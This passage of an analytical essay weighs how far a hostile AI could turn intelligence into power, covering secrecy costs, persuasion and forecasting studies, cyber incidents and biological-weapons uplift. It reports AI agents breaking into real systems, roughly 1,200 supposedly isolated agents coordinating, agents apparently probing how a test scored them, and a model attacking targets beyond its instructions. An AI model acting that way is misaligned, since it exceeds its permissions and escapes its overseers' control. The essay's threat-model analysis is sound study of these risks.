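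Harm is also often easier than benefit, because a project needs many things to work and an attacker only has to break one of them. A hospital needs electricity, water, drugs and staff, and an attacker can close it by taking away any one of these. An attacker doesn't need evidence that would satisfy a regulator either.

How much these limits would hold back a hostile AI depends on its goal. An AI that only wanted to do damage might need very few steps. One that wanted to stay in control afterwards would need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and people run the industries that supply them. There are far too few robots to replace those people, so the AI would have to keep them working or wait many years for enough robots.

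The table compares a hostile AI with an equally capable one that works lawfully.

| Constraint | Effect on the hostile AI |
|---|---|
| Physical laws, chaos and hard computations | The same |
| Time for cells to grow or concrete to set | The same for each step, though destruction may take fewer steps |
| Trials, permits and consent | Weaker, because it can ignore them |
| Organisations that are slow to change | Weaker, and sometimes a help, because they are also slow to fix known security faults |
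| Missing data | Stronger if it has to hide its experiments |
| Laboratories, robots and workers | Stronger, because owners and suppliers can refuse |
| Compute | Stronger, because whoever runs the chips can switch them off |

Secrecy is a cost that lawful projects mostly avoid. Suppose each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p, people discover and stop the AI with probability c, and otherwise it tries again. The chance that it eventually succeeds is

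p / (p + c)

If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success and nobody ever discovers the AI, it is certain to succeed eventually if it keeps trying. If each attempt also carries a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and stopped, its overall chance of success falls to about one in three. A drug company can fail fourteen times and still try a fifteenth drug, but a hostile AI might not get a second attempt. More intelligence would presumably make success more likely and discovery less likely, but hiding also takes time. An AI that buys equipment in small amounts, or avoids experiments that someone might notice, works more slowly than one that can order openly.

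### Power and intelligence

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that debates about dangerous AI focus on the wrong quantity and should focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes a diagram from the essay that contrasts two views of how people might lose control of AI. On one view, a more capable system becomes more powerful almost automatically, while on Narayanan and Kapoor's view, institutions and rules determine how much power it gets. They are confident that this works, and write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling an AI without first giving it the right aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

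The researcher Katja Grace made a more detailed case in 2022 in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use what millions of people have discovered and built. David Chapman makes a similar point in *Better without AI*. For hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees, and he thinks their power grew later because culture accumulated, not because they became innately cleverer.

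Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI might also have less access to society's wealth than people do, because it may have no right to own property, people may not trust it, and its wages would go to its owner.

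Grace adds that intelligence seems to be a modest advantage among people. According to figures she cites, someone with an IQ of 130 earns roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. She answers the objection that people are too similar for such comparisons to tell us much by arguing that the human range can be wide. In chess, the best and worst people are about 2,000 Elo rating points apart, while estimates of the gap between amateur and random play range from 400 to 2,800 points.

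Chess is an awkward example for her, though, because the wide range of human skill evidently didn't stop machines from going far beyond it. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, recounts that after a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything to the pair.

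Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. The American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, while physicists don't run the world despite their intelligence. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain gained enormously from having many people like him. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outwit everyone.

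These are good arguments against a sudden takeover by one system a little above human level, but they are weaker against large numbers of superintelligent systems, as Grace partly concedes. She thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating, the two things that made Bob more powerful than Alice. She also thinks AI systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could take over. A reader replying to Patel suggests that thousands of nearly identical copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and all work towards the same goal.

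Extra intelligence can also be worth more in a competition. Grace notes that nobody can make a fork twice as good as today's, so a brilliant fork designer adds little. In a contest, however, the reward depends on being better than the opponent, and a small advantage can decide who gets everything. The plateau that Kording and Marinescu expect in economic output would not apply there. But the opponents might have AI too. Grace imagines superb virtual prosecutors facing superb virtual defence lawyers, with the same verdicts as before.

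### How intelligence might buy power

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but points out that they hire physicists. On this view, intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power, and an AI could hire people too. The example is of limited help because a president who hires physicists already has power. An AI that started with none would have to earn or steal money, persuade people to help it, or take control of computers.

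There is already some evidence about how fast an AI could make money. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch gave its AI $100,000 to bet on Kalshi, a market where people trade on future events. The portfolio has grown by 6 per cent since June 2026. If it grew by 6 per cent every three months, it would double in about three years. A developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a large part, and a market of this kind couldn't absorb the same rate of growth for much longer.

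### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions in 2025. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is not normal technology* says that both predictions are already proving false.

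In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, still ranked its professional forecasters above AI and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July that AI had reached parity with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth.

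This is fast progress, but it shows AI matching human forecasters rather than outperforming them. An AI would win half of all tournaments even if AI and human entrants were equally good and equally numerous. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls such tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though its author works with Preseen and has reason to promote AI forecasting. He thinks AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour. That would help less against a team of people who used AI for their research, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

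A hostile AI would also need to make conditional forecasts. Someone planning a coup has to predict what would happen if the army received a certain order, which is harder than predicting who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago. Experts at the institute think AI is still behind the best people on conditional questions, but they are still preparing a proper test.

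The results on persuasion are more dramatic. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

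In a later experiment, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The AI normally replied within a second and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI stopped outperforming the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length.

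The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 in a normal conversation and 12 in a slow one. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants could hardly tell. This is worrying because a hostile AI would have no reason to be accurate. But an advantage that depends on the number of claims might be smaller in speech, which the experiments didn't test, because 294 words take about two minutes to say.

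Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7p, while AI increased it by about 21p.

Most of the AI's effect on participants' opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. It had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI could talk to the same people repeatedly, but nobody has measured whether that would make the effect last.

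Giving a few pence to a stranger's charity is only slightly against one's interest, and changing one's mind about a policy isn't against it at all. The human persuaders also worked alone, without AI, and couldn't paste in prepared text. So the experiments don't strictly refute the prediction about persuasion, but they weaken the belief behind it, that trained people are already close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, which predates all of these results, defends the forecasting prediction by arguing that huge amounts of computation don't help in forecasting as they do in chess, and that better AI also improves the people who use it. That defence is holding up better for forecasting than for live conversation, where people can't type fast enough to use the extra help.

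For a hostile AI, the average persuasive effect may matter less than the largest effects on individuals. Changing public opinion across a country would take lasting effects on millions of people, but an AI that wanted access to a building might need to convince only one employee, and it could approach thousands. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of people. But these were paid volunteers talking about policy, whereas an employee whom a stranger asks to break the rules risks losing their job and can report the request.

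### Cyber operations

Attacks on computers involve less physical delay than any other kind of harm. An attacker can copy software for free, often learns within seconds whether an attempt worked, and doesn't have to ship anything.

AI agents have already accessed real systems without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models also entered real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

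These agents do not seem to have been seeking power. METR thought the ones at OpenAI were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them. Still, the incident supports the claim, which a reader made to Patel, that many copies could cooperate. It also shows that discovery can be slow. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a long delay given that the software works in seconds.

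People did respond once they knew. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. An AI with long-term plans would have lost time and freedom by being noticed, and c in the formula above stands for that loss.

Later tests suggest the ability is growing. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its instructions in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 per cent. The attacks were simulated, and the safeguards exist to prevent such behaviour, so the figures don't show how often the released model would do the same.

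Breaking into computers gives an attacker only what those computers hold or control. That could include money, secrets and more computing power, which would help an AI get other things. Physical damage is usually harder to cause. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, was reportedly the work of two governments, which tested it on similar centrifuges first. An attacker who can't get hold of the equipment has to guess how it will behave. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before anyone exploits them, though organisations that are slow to install the fixes would benefit less.

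### Biological weapons

Somebody has to make a biological weapon in a laboratory, because it can't be copied like software. Living material grows no faster for a criminal than for a drug company. The maker can skip years of safety trials, but still has to check that the weapon has been produced and works.

People with considerable resources have failed at that work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to try to make biological weapons in the early 1990s, but none of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone. Its 1995 attack in Tokyo, which killed more than a dozen people, used a chemical weapon. A superintelligent adviser might have corrected some of the cult's mistakes, but its members would still have had to carry out the advice competently.

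The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, and the trial with 153 novices found no clear advantage from mid-2025 models.

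Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) expresses more concern about experienced groups. It says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat all of its tests. But the concern makes sense, because a well-resourced group already has a laboratory and people with practical skills, but may lack expertise.

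A hostile AI would be in the opposite position, because it would have the expertise but couldn't do the physical work itself. It would have to get people to do that work by paying, persuading or deceiving them, and any of them might become suspicious. If it needed ten helpers and each had a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 40 per cent.
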